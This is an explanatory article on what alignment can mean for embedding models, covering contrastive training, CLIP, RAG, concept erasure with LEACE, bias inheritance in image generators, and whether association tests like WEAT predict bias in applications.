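# What alignment means for embedding models that never act or speak

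## How embedding models work and where they sit in larger systems

An embedding model, or encoder, is a machine-learning model that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Training arranges the vectors so that items with similar content lie close together. A computer can then compare two items by comparing their vectors, which is fast enough to do across millions of documents. Search engines and recommendation feeds use these comparisons. Chatbots use encoders to look up information and process images, image generators use them to process prompts, and some robots use them to process camera footage.

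An encoder only turns its input into vectors. It doesn't write answers or take actions, so most concerns about AI alignment (roughly, whether an AI system does what people want, though definitions differ) seem not to apply to it. Whether they do depends on how the encoder produces the vectors and how the rest of the system uses them.

### A ranking in two dimensions

Real embeddings are long. Google's encoder Gemini Embedding 2, which Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in the paper *Gemini Embedding 2*, puts out 3,072 numbers for each item. Two are enough to show the method. Suppose someone searches for "how do I get red wine out of a tablecloth", and the encoder places that query at the point (4, 3). Three documents are on file, with invented coordinates:

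| Document | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blot the stain, then cover it with salt" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1 |
| "Red wine gets its colour from grape skins" | (10, 0) | 0.80 | 2 |
| "The library opens at nine" | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | 3 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

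cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

For the salt page, that gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. Without the division, the grape-skin page would rank first, with 40 against 24, only because its vector is long. Some systems do rank by the undivided product, so the choice of score is part of the design.

The arithmetic doesn't measure whether a page is true or safe to follow. A page that recommended mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a poisonous gas, could be as close to the query as the page about salt. The meaning of closeness depends on how the model was trained.

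### Contrastive training and CLIP

Developers make most encoders by contrastive training. They collect pairs of items that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a web search and a fitting page. The training procedure then adjusts the encoder's weights, batch by batch, so that partners move together and everything else moves apart. In its usual form the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) for one query is

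loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's cosine similarity to its partner, and each s⁻ is its similarity to one of the non-partners. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how much narrow gaps in similarity affect the loss. If the salt page is the right partner and τ is 0.1, the fraction is about 0.83 and the loss is about 0.18. The grape-skin page causes nearly all of that loss, so the next adjustment mostly pushes that page away from the query and hardly moves the library page. Near misses like the grape-skin page are so useful in training that developers deliberately add them as "hard negatives", as Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) did for *EmbeddingGemma 2*, a small open encoder from Google that handles text, images, audio and video.

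This loss reflects only which items were paired in the data. If photographs of nurses were mostly paired with captions about women, placing "nurse" and "woman" close together would lower the loss, so training would tend to do that even if nobody intended it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same method to images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one encoder for images and one for text so that both produce vectors in a shared space. They used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for half a million terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raised the similarity of the 32,768 real pairs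 and lowered that of the rest. The team had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly.

A shared space makes it possible to classify images without any training for the task. The user writes out the candidate labels as short texts, embeds them, and picks the one closest to the image. In the notation of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, with φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder, the predicted class of an image x is

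argmaxₖ cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

where tₖ is the text "A photo of a ..." completed with the name of class k, and argmax means "the k for which this is largest". On ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matched an older network, ResNet-50, which had needed ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

Zero-shot classification depends a good deal on how people write the labels. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% on ImageNet by replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." They also note that a text encoder given only the word "boxer" cannot tell the dog from the athlete. The classifier always picks the highest-scoring label, so if it scores a photograph of a person against a list of insults, it will assign the person an insult unless someone adds "none of these" to the list.

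### Text encoders made from language models

The leading text encoders are now built from language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) depends only on that token and the ones before it. This suits predicting the next word but is a poor basis for summarizing a whole passage.

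*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) converts a left-to-right language model into an embedding model in three steps. The first removes the left-to-right restriction, so that every token can draw on every other. This step alone usually lowers performance. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 44.0 to 30.6 on MTEB, a benchmark that averages scores over 56 datasets. The second step briefly trains the model to fill in masked words using the context on both sides. The third is contrastive training without labelled pairs. The model processes the same sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the two slightly different results are treated as a matching pair. Averaging the token vectors gives one vector per text. After all three steps, the Llama model scored 56.2, and training models of this size took less than five hours on a single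 graphics processor.

Later developers have kept the idea and simplified it. Schechter Vera and colleagues started with Google's language model Gemma 4, lifted the restriction and skipped the masked-word step. Gemini Embedding 2 likewise starts from Gemini's weights, and the encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) start from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Until recently it was unclear why these encoders do so well, because they were also bigger than their rivals and had been trained on far more text. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, trained a conventional encoder and a language model of equal size on the same data, then gave both the same contrastive training. The conventional encoder did better, scoring 54.8 to the language model's 52.9 among the larger English models. A language model that had already been trained on about 10 trillion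 tokens scored 57.6 after the same contrastive training, so the advantage seems to come from the earlier training and not from the architecture. A language model's prejudices may well carry over along with its competence, but these scores cannot settle that, because they are for tasks such as retrieval and clustering.

### Four places for an encoder

The simplest way to use an embedding model is on its own, as a search or ranking engine. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) describes encoders that Tencent built for the Chinese app WeChat, for uses including retrieval and recommendation, and reports improvements in 14 live trials with users. The encoder's vectors go to a sorting step, which has no access to the original texts. A person then gets an ordered list and cannot see which items fell below the cutoff or why.

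Squeezing a text of any length into a fixed number of coordinates also has a mathematical price. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d an encoder needs if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query is to put exactly that set on top. They require the wanted documents to beat all others by a score gap of 2γ. Each set then needs its own query vector, the query vectors for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. The result is

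d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a million documents, sets of a thousand and a gap of 0.2, d must be at least 3,296, already more than Gemini Embedding 2 offers. For sets of a hundred the figure is only 425. Nobody will ever want most of these sets, so the bound is no verdict on everyday search. It does show that some combinations of documents can be out of reach of any query, however well someone trains the encoder.

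In the second position, the encoder is a retriever that fetches documents for a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced this set-up, usually called RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and embedded each one. For every question, the retriever picked the highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training), and the system joined their text to the question as input for the language model. In this original version, the retriever's score also set how much each passage counted towards the answer.

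The language model in a RAG system therefore receives ordinary text. It can read every word of a retrieved passage, including words that had no visible effect on the embedding, but it cannot see the millions of passages that were not retrieved. The retriever determines which passages the model can use as evidence, but it does not fully determine the answer, because the model can also draw on its own knowledge. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

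An encoder can also process images for a multimodal language model, which takes in images and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a much-copied model of this type. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, a trained matrix converts them to the format of word embeddings, and the language model processes them as if they were extra words. Training changed the matrix and, later, the language model, but the encoder was frozen, meaning that it kept the weights OpenAI had given it.

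This is a tighter bottleneck than RAG, because the language model never receives the pixels. If the encoder maps two different scenes to the same vectors, the language model cannot tell them apart by reasoning. LLaVA uses the encoder's grid of vectors, but classification with CLIP uses one vector for the whole image, so testing an encoder on that single vector does not quite measure what the language model receives.

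Robots can have the same arrangement. *LLaRA* (2024) starts from a trained LLaVA and tunes the language model and the connecting layer into a robot's policy, the part of a system that chooses what to say or do. This tuning doesn't change CLIP's image encoder. If the encoder loses information from a camera image, the robot can't use that information unless another sensor supplies it.

Frozen encoders remain in use, and a single one can end up in several products. The audio encoder in EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, is bit-for-bit identical to the one in two of the Gemma 4 language models. But separate encoders are no longer universal. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has none. It uses a single 35-million-parameter matrix to feed patches of the raw image straight into the language model, where the larger models in the family use a 550-million-parameter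 vision encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that the early-to-middle layers of the 12-billion-parameter model nevertheless come to act as an encoder. If so, the model still performs an encoder's function but has no separate encoder that one could take out and test.

The fourth position is at the input of an image generator. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, used CLIP's text encoder with its weights frozen. The generator receives one vector for each token of the prompt, not the words themselves. The encoder also has a length limit, which Radford and colleagues set at 76 tokens, so the end of a long prompt may not reach the generator. If the vectors for "a doctor" are already skewed towards one sex, the generator starts with that bias.

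### What could be wrong with a model that only measures closeness

An encoder cannot refuse a request, lie to anyone or pursue a goal. As *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) points out, a safety-trained chat model declines a harmful query, while an ordinary encoder represents its malicious intent. The encoder is then doing its job correctly, because finding matching documents requires a faithful representation of that intent.

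An embedding model might place some groups of people closer to "criminal" or further from "engineer". It might give more weight to a word on a sticker than to the object the sticker is on, or place a dangerous document nearest to a medical question. The people harmed by these errors, such as a job applicant ranked far down a list or someone standing next to a robot, seldom chose the model and usually don't know it exists.

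Whether a flaw in the vectors reaches those people is a separate question, and harder to establish. Inheritance means that a property of the encoder causes a matching property in the behaviour of the system built on it. When a multimodal model describes a woman in a white coat as a nurse, the mistake may come from CLIP or from the text its language model was trained on, and the description looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires changing one component while holding the other fixed. Frozen encoders make that possible. Schlarmann and colleagues put a modified CLIP into LLaVA without retraining anything else, and the system still worked.

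## What alignment can mean for a model with no behaviour

The best-known definition of alignment depends on what an AI is trying to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he called a system "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". His example of the opposite is an AI that wants a great many paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. The definition doesn't require competence. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misheard the date is still intent aligned if it was trying to help.

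Christiano calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, but an encoder isn't trying to do anything. CLIP puts a photograph through a fixed series of calculations and produces the same vector whether a museum or a stalker wants it. Training CLIP to lower a contrastive loss didn't give it a goal, because only the training procedure computed that loss, and nothing in the encoder works to keep it low once training stops. By Christiano's definition, then, an encoder that places "nurse" next to "woman" is neither aligned nor misaligned.

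Looking at behaviour instead of intentions doesn't help much. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) divides the field into behavioural approaches, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, and representational approaches, which examine the numbers inside it. For an encoder the two are nearly the same, because its output is a representation, and someone still has to say which representations are good.

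### Vectors free of harmful content

One answer is that an aligned encoder leaves out whatever is harmful. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, put this as a condition on an ideal encoder E. Let E₀ be the original CLIP encoder, for either images or text, and let c be an imaginary operation that removes the unsafe content from an input x and leaves the rest alone. The ideal encoder then satisfies

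E(x) ≈ E(c(x)) ≈ E₀(c(x))

where ≈ means high cosine similarity. If x is the caption "a man with a bloody knife in a kitchen", c(x) might be "a man cooking in a kitchen", and the new encoder should give both captions roughly the vector that CLIP gave the second. If a caption was safe from the start, c changes nothing and the new encoder should agree with the old one. The attraction is that a single change to the encoder could protect every search engine, image generator and multimodal model built on it.

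Nobody can write c down. Poppi and colleagues accept that a closed definition of safety is infeasible, and they work from a list of 28 categories and 578 finer concepts. Few people would dispute including cruelty, but the list also includes "mental health issues", and its concepts under "discrimination" include "LGBTQ+ individuals" as well as "homophobia". Taken literally, the list would require the encoder to remove mentions of gay people. The condition also requires the encoder to match the original CLIP on everything that c leaves in. If CLIP's vector for "a photo of a nurse" leans female, the ideal encoder's vector must lean the same way.

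A more basic problem is that placing two things close together doesn't endorse either of them. If someone types "I want to end my life" into a search box, a good encoder places that query near a crisis line's page. But suicide is one of the 28 categories, and an encoder that replaced the query with a cheerful paraphrase would search for the wrong thing. Similarly, content moderators looking for copies of a violent video need violent scenes to lie close to one another and far from harmless ones, but the ideal encoder places each violent scene at the same point as its harmless counterpart. Cleaned vectors might suit a picture generator for children, but moderators couldn't use them to find the copies.

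### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Cognitive scientists and some machine-learning researchers use the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree, as defined in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). This kind of alignment has no direct connection to harm. For an encoder, the other system is often a group of people. For example, Reis and La Cava say that a model should represent "bicycle" as more like "unicycle" than like "giraffe".

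*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines representational alignment as the share of similarity comparisons on which an encoder and people agree. Each comparison is a judgement of which of two objects is closer to a third. A set of n objects gives n(n−1)(n−2)/2 comparisons, or 485,100 for a hundred objects. People give their own answers, and the encoder's are calculated from the distances between its embeddings.

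To work out what this agreement is good for, they imagine a game. Alice sees a new object and can describe it to Bob only by answering such questions. If Bob's picture of the objects differs from Alice's on a share ε of the questions, each answer reaches him as if over a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. It then carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. At ε = 0.1 that is about 0.53 bits, and at ε = 0.5 it is nothing. At ε = 0.9 it is back to 0.53, because Bob can do well by reversing everything he hears. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape: models with high or low agreement should learn a new category from a few examples more easily than models in the middle.

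Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern among 491 vision models, which they compared with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The more human-like models also coped better with sketches and with photographs that fool most classifiers, even after a correction for their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These are correlations across models that differ in many other ways, and they concern accuracy, not harm. The U-shape also makes the score an odd standard of alignment, because in theory a model that gets every comparison backwards learns as well as one that gets them all right.

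Muttenthaler and colleagues consider representational alignment neither necessary for aligned outputs nor enough to guarantee them. Two sorting programs can return the same list while working quite differently, and two networks can start from similar representations but produce different outputs. The researchers still expect some connection, because early representations limit what the later parts of a system will learn to do.

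Another weakness of the score as an ethical standard is that it counts people's judgements as correct. If the people in the study judge a nurse to be more like a woman than like a man, an encoder scores higher for reproducing the stereotype. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that developers need to consider which humans they align a model with, and what biases could follow. The choice of people matters much more when they judge whether "immigrant" is closer to "neighbour" or to "criminal" than when they answer the question about bicycles.

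### Alignment relative to a use

One can also hold that an encoder is aligned or misaligned only as part of some system. An employer ranking job applicants and a historian looking for women in nineteenth-century chemistry could use the same embedding of a biography. Gender information in that embedding is a liability in the employer's ranking, but the historian needs it.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of privacy. They consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the X-rays, so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The embeddings may also reveal that a patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are a common treatment for collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis alone makes a tube more likely. He, Li and colleagues count as a leak only what the embeddings reveal about the tube beyond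 that. The same embeddings can therefore be acceptable for one authorised task and leaky for another.

This definition handles the moderator and the historian better than the others do, but it is awkward for testing an encoder before release, because a developer who publishes the weights doesn't know what people will build with them. The developer can also answer any complaint by saying that whoever built on the encoder should have dealt with the problem. That is sometimes a fair answer, but some problems are mathematically impossible for those people to deal with.

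### What later components can and cannot mend

Let Z be some fact about an input X, such as whether the object in front of a robot is a knife. Let E be the embedding of the camera image and Y what the robot finally does. If the input affects Y only through E, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; E) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. Each step can lose information about the knife, but no step can add any, which is why LLaVA's language model cannot make up for what CLIP's vectors leave out.

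The inequality doesn't stop a later component from ignoring information in the embedding. For example, a program that gives every job applicant the same score ignores the gender information in their vectors. So if the encoder keeps something unwanted, developers can in principle fix the problem in either the encoder or the later component. They have to fix the encoder if it has dropped something useful, unless the system has another route to the input, such as a second sensor or the text of a retrieved page.

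Poppi and colleagues ask only for high cosine similarity between the vectors of a violent image and its cleaned version. The two vectors still differ slightly, and a later network might learn to magnify that difference.

Information and bias are different. An image generator that draws a man for every prompt about a doctor is severely biased, even though the sex of the person it draws carries no information about the prompt's vector. Removing gender from the embeddings would prevent the generator from inheriting their bias, but it could still have learned a bias from its own training images.

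### Erasing an attribute from the vectors

Suppose a developer decides to remove gender from an embedding. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves exactly when this succeeds against linear predictors, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. The result covers all convex losses, which include the usual ones for training classifiers. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's expected loss on a group is never lower than it would be if every member had the group's average vector. If all groups share the same average, the predictor can therefore do no better than if everyone had the same vector.

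Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the difference between the groups. Four biographies with invented two-number embeddings show what happens:

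| Biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Second woman | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| First man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second man | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the erasure, the sign of the first number shows the person's sex. The women average (1, 0) and the men (−1, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated in this example, so LEACE sets the first one to zero. Both groups now average (0, 0), and the best-fitting linear predictor gives everybody a 50% chance of being a woman. But a program can still identify the sex of all four people correctly by squaring the second number, which gives 4 for each woman and 1 for each man.

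This limit matters in practice because language models and image generators are non-linear. He and colleagues applied LEACE to face photographs embedded by four encoders, including CLIP. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random photograph with the erased attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as it must. On new photographs, linear predictors scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear predictor without damaging the rest of the vector is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

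Even an erasure that prevents every predictor from recovering information from the embedding alone can fail if a later component has other information. In an example from He and colleagues, W and Z are two independent coin flips, and the embedding after erasure records only whether they match. The embedding alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly. Real systems often have such extra information. A multimodal chatbot, for instance, receives the user's question as well as the image vectors.

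Belrose and colleagues also tested the method on biographies embedded by BERT, an older language model. A linear classifier predicted each person's profession from the embedding, and it recognised women and men in the same profession at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasing gender cut the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the embeddings with gender erased, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because erasure equalises women and men over the whole collection, while the gap compares them within one profession.

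The X-rays show how much that distinction can matter. In the collection that He and colleagues used, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. A useful linear score for collapsed lungs will therefore tend to be higher, on average, for patients with tubes, and LEACE removes exactly that kind of difference. He and colleagues proved that when a task and an attribute go together like this, an embedding cannot do all of the following:

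- keep a linear signal for the task
- hide the attribute from linear predictors across all patients
- hide it from linear predictors within each diagnosis.

Using LEACE to erase information about the tube from a chest X-ray encoder's embeddings cut a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. When He and colleagues erased the tube only within each diagnosis, the detector still scored 0.865. The best predictors detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis about equally well after either erasure (0.771 and 0.767, down from 0.870). So choosing the right erasure requires knowing the task, which favours defining alignment relative to a use.

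### Whether a skewed prompt skews the pictures

Erasure limits what a later component could work out from a vector. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, asked what an image generator will actually draw. They studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt's embedding. Their theorem concerns prompts such as "nurse", "woman nurse" and "man nurse". If the vector e for "nurse" is close enough to the one for "woman nurse", the generator will draw almost nothing but women. Close enough means

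‖e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

where T is the length of the noise-removal process. The pictures for "nurse" then differ from those for "woman nurse" by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They differ from the pictures for "man nurse" by at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof assumes that the generator responds smoothly to its prompt, meaning that a small change in the vector changes each noise-removal step by at most L times as much. It also assumes that the pictures for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" hardly overlap.

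Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that balanced pictures require an unbiased prompt embedding, but the theorem supports only a weaker claim. It rules out balance only when two vectors almost coincide, a condition they call "an extremely strong requirement". It doesn't rule out balanced pictures from a vector for "nurse" that leans moderately towards women. Even a perfectly placed vector wouldn't guarantee balance, because the generator's training images could skew the pictures.

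So the case for moderate bias rests on their experiments. In the first, they used pictures of people in 146 professions made by the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, and found a mild correlation between the share of men in the pictures and the gender lean of CLIP's text embeddings. But the generator had also learned from unbalanced images. The researchers also used a CLIP model to sort the pictures into men and women, so bias in CLIP could have affected both measurements.

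To separate the embedding from the training images, they trained a small diffusion model from scratch. Its 36,000 synthetic training pictures showed nurses, philosophers and generic people, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The prompts used an older set of word embeddings with well-documented biases:

| Prompt | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Women among the generated pictures |
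|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.441 | 0.255 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.547 | 0.534 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.176 | 0.290 | 44.6% |

The pictures lean the same way as the embeddings, and unequal numbers in the training data can't explain it. But only 109 nurses and 130 philosophers remained after the researchers threw out unclear pictures. The figure for nurses is about two standard errors from an even split, and the one for philosophers is only a little over one. The difference between nurses and philosophers is more convincing, at about 2.3 standard errors, but it comes from a single trained model. If the difference is real, the generator inherited the bias in a fairly weak form.

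Embeddings can also favour stereotypes when they are used only to grade an image generator. Developers often do this grading with CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses and scored every photograph against both words. Photographs of men scored 0.02 higher on average than those of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and female nurses would therefore score higher than a balanced one, and a developer who picked the highest-scoring generator would end up with the stereotypes. Scoring each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score made the results roughly independent of the mix of men and women.

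## Association tests and whether they predict bias in use

Kuchlous and colleagues judged the gender lean of "nurse" by comparing its similarity to "woman" with its similarity to "man". The standard tool for such comparisons is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Many people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference as a sign that these people associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness. WEAT uses cosine similarities between embeddings in place of reaction times.

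### The test on six words

WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Suppose X holds three jobs that people might stereotype as male (mechanic, captain, tailor) and Y three that they might stereotype as female (nurse, nanny, librarian). A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman". Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

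s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Invented similarities give these scores:

| Word | List | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | X | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Captain | X | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Tailor | X | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Nanny | Y | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Librarian | Y | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

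The scores average 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of all six scores:

d = (0.10 − (−0.10)) / 0.148 ≈ 1.35

Since d cannot exceed 2, this is a large effect. A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce it. The six words can be split evenly between X and Y in 20 ways, and the test computes the difference for each. Only the original assignment and the one that swaps "tailor" with "librarian" give a difference of 0.20 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Real tests use longer lists, and with eight words on each side there are already 12,870 assignments.

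Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, an older model that was trained on web text and gives every word one fixed vector. They reproduced eight well-known findings from the psychological test, some harmless, like the preference for flowers. When they compared men's and women's names with words for career and family, the effect size d was 1.81.

A large d is easy to misread. Adding the same amount to every association score doesn't change d, so a large value doesn't show that either group lies closer to the unpleasant words. In the test of age bias, d was 1.21 in favour of young people's names, but *ML-EAT* (2024) reports that both sets of names lay closer to the pleasant words, the young names more so. Dividing every score by a hundred doesn't change d either. For the six jobs, d would still be 1.35 if the largest association score were 0.002, a gap that would seldom change a search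 ranking.

### From single words to nine commercial and open encoders

Modern encoders take in whole texts, so *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) puts the test words into sentences and applies the same formulas to the sentence embeddings. Researchers have also applied the formulas to embeddings of photographs. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a test can use photographs of people as targets and words as attributes.

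Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, ran a simpler relative of WEAT on nine text encoders from developers including OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Cohere. For nearly 60 professions, they subtracted each encoder's association with "man" from its association with "woman", and did the same for "boy" and "girl". Positive scores lean female. Four of the encoders show how far the results varied:

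| Encoder | Approximate range of scores | Most female-leaning | Most male-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI, voyage-01 | −0.02 to 0.02 | Socialite, secretary, nanny | Mechanic, chief, skipper |
| AI21, v1-embed | −0.02 to 0.03 | Nurse, nanny, housekeeper | Captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon, titan-embed-text-v1 | −0.10 to 0.15 | Secretary, hairdresser, nurse | Maestro, manager, captain |
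| TU Darmstadt, msmarco-distilbert | −0.20 to 0.50 | Housekeeper, nurse | Philosopher, janitor, magician |

Caring jobs tended to be closer to female words and leadership jobs to male words, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's ada-002 and Meta's Llama 2 placed "CEO" closer to the female words, and an encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did the same with "sheriff". The results also depended on which gendered words were compared. Cohere's encoder placed "lawyer" and "accountant" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

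Rakivnenko and colleagues' numbers don't quite establish their conclusion that some encoders are far more biased than others, because encoders differ in how widely they spread their similarities. An encoder that gives almost any two texts a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9 will produce small gaps, but a search engine sorts by similarity, so a small gap can still decide which text comes first. Llama 2 placed every profession closer to the female words, "construction worker" by more than 0.2. Perhaps its vectors for "woman" and "girl" are closer to everything. WEAT would cancel out such a shift, because it compares the professions with one another.

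### Hundreds of trained models and no reliable link

Association tests such as WEAT are intrinsic measures, which researchers compute from the embeddings alone. Extrinsic measures assess bias in the results of a task that uses the embeddings, such as how often a hiring program rejects qualified women compared with qualified men. Many researchers have altered embeddings to lower WEAT scores, hoping that extrinsic bias would fall as well.

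In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked whether association tests predict bias in use. They knew of no earlier study that had. They started with word embeddings from two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made many versions of them, some more biased and some less. They did this by removing sentences from the training text, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then froze each set of embeddings, trained a new model on top of it for a task, and compared the embeddings' WEAT score with the bias in the model's results.

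One task was working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a collection of pairs such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". A biased system links the pronoun to the physician more often in the first version. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared accuracy across the groups targeted, such as men and women.

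WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with bias across the experiments. The scores correlated moderately with bias in the pronoun task when the embeddings came from word2vec, but not when they came from fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. The English hate speech results showed no overall correlation. In Spanish, most conditions showed no correlation and a few showed a negative one.

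The embeddings did seem to affect hate speech detection, but not in a way that WEAT predicted. With unaltered fastText embeddings, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower for tweets about men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to measure bias in the application itself.

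### Matching the two measures

The word lists might explain part of this failure. One WEAT test measures whether maths words lie closer to male words than arts words do, while WinoBias tests for bias about jobs such as physician and secretary. An embedding could be biased about jobs but not school subjects. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with WEAT lists drawn from the task's own data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotyped jobs as targets and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias for each comparison.

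| Task and kind of bias | Correlation with standard WEAT lists | Correlation with matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover both embedding algorithms and several accuracy measures. Matching the lists changed the correlation for pronouns from almost none to very strong, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the positions of single words in the embedding space are a poor guide to how the detector will classify a whole tweet.

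Part of the improvement may have come from how the researchers adjusted the embeddings, not from the lists. When they measured bias with the WinoBias jobs, they also used those jobs and similar words to make the embeddings more or less biased. For the standard lists, they had moved words for careers, science and the arts. The strong correlation therefore shows that moving "secretary" towards "she" changes both the WEAT score and the results on the pronoun task, but not that a matched WEAT score could pick the fairest of several unadjusted encoders.

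Even in the pronoun task, an embedding with a matched score of zero had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of the task test.

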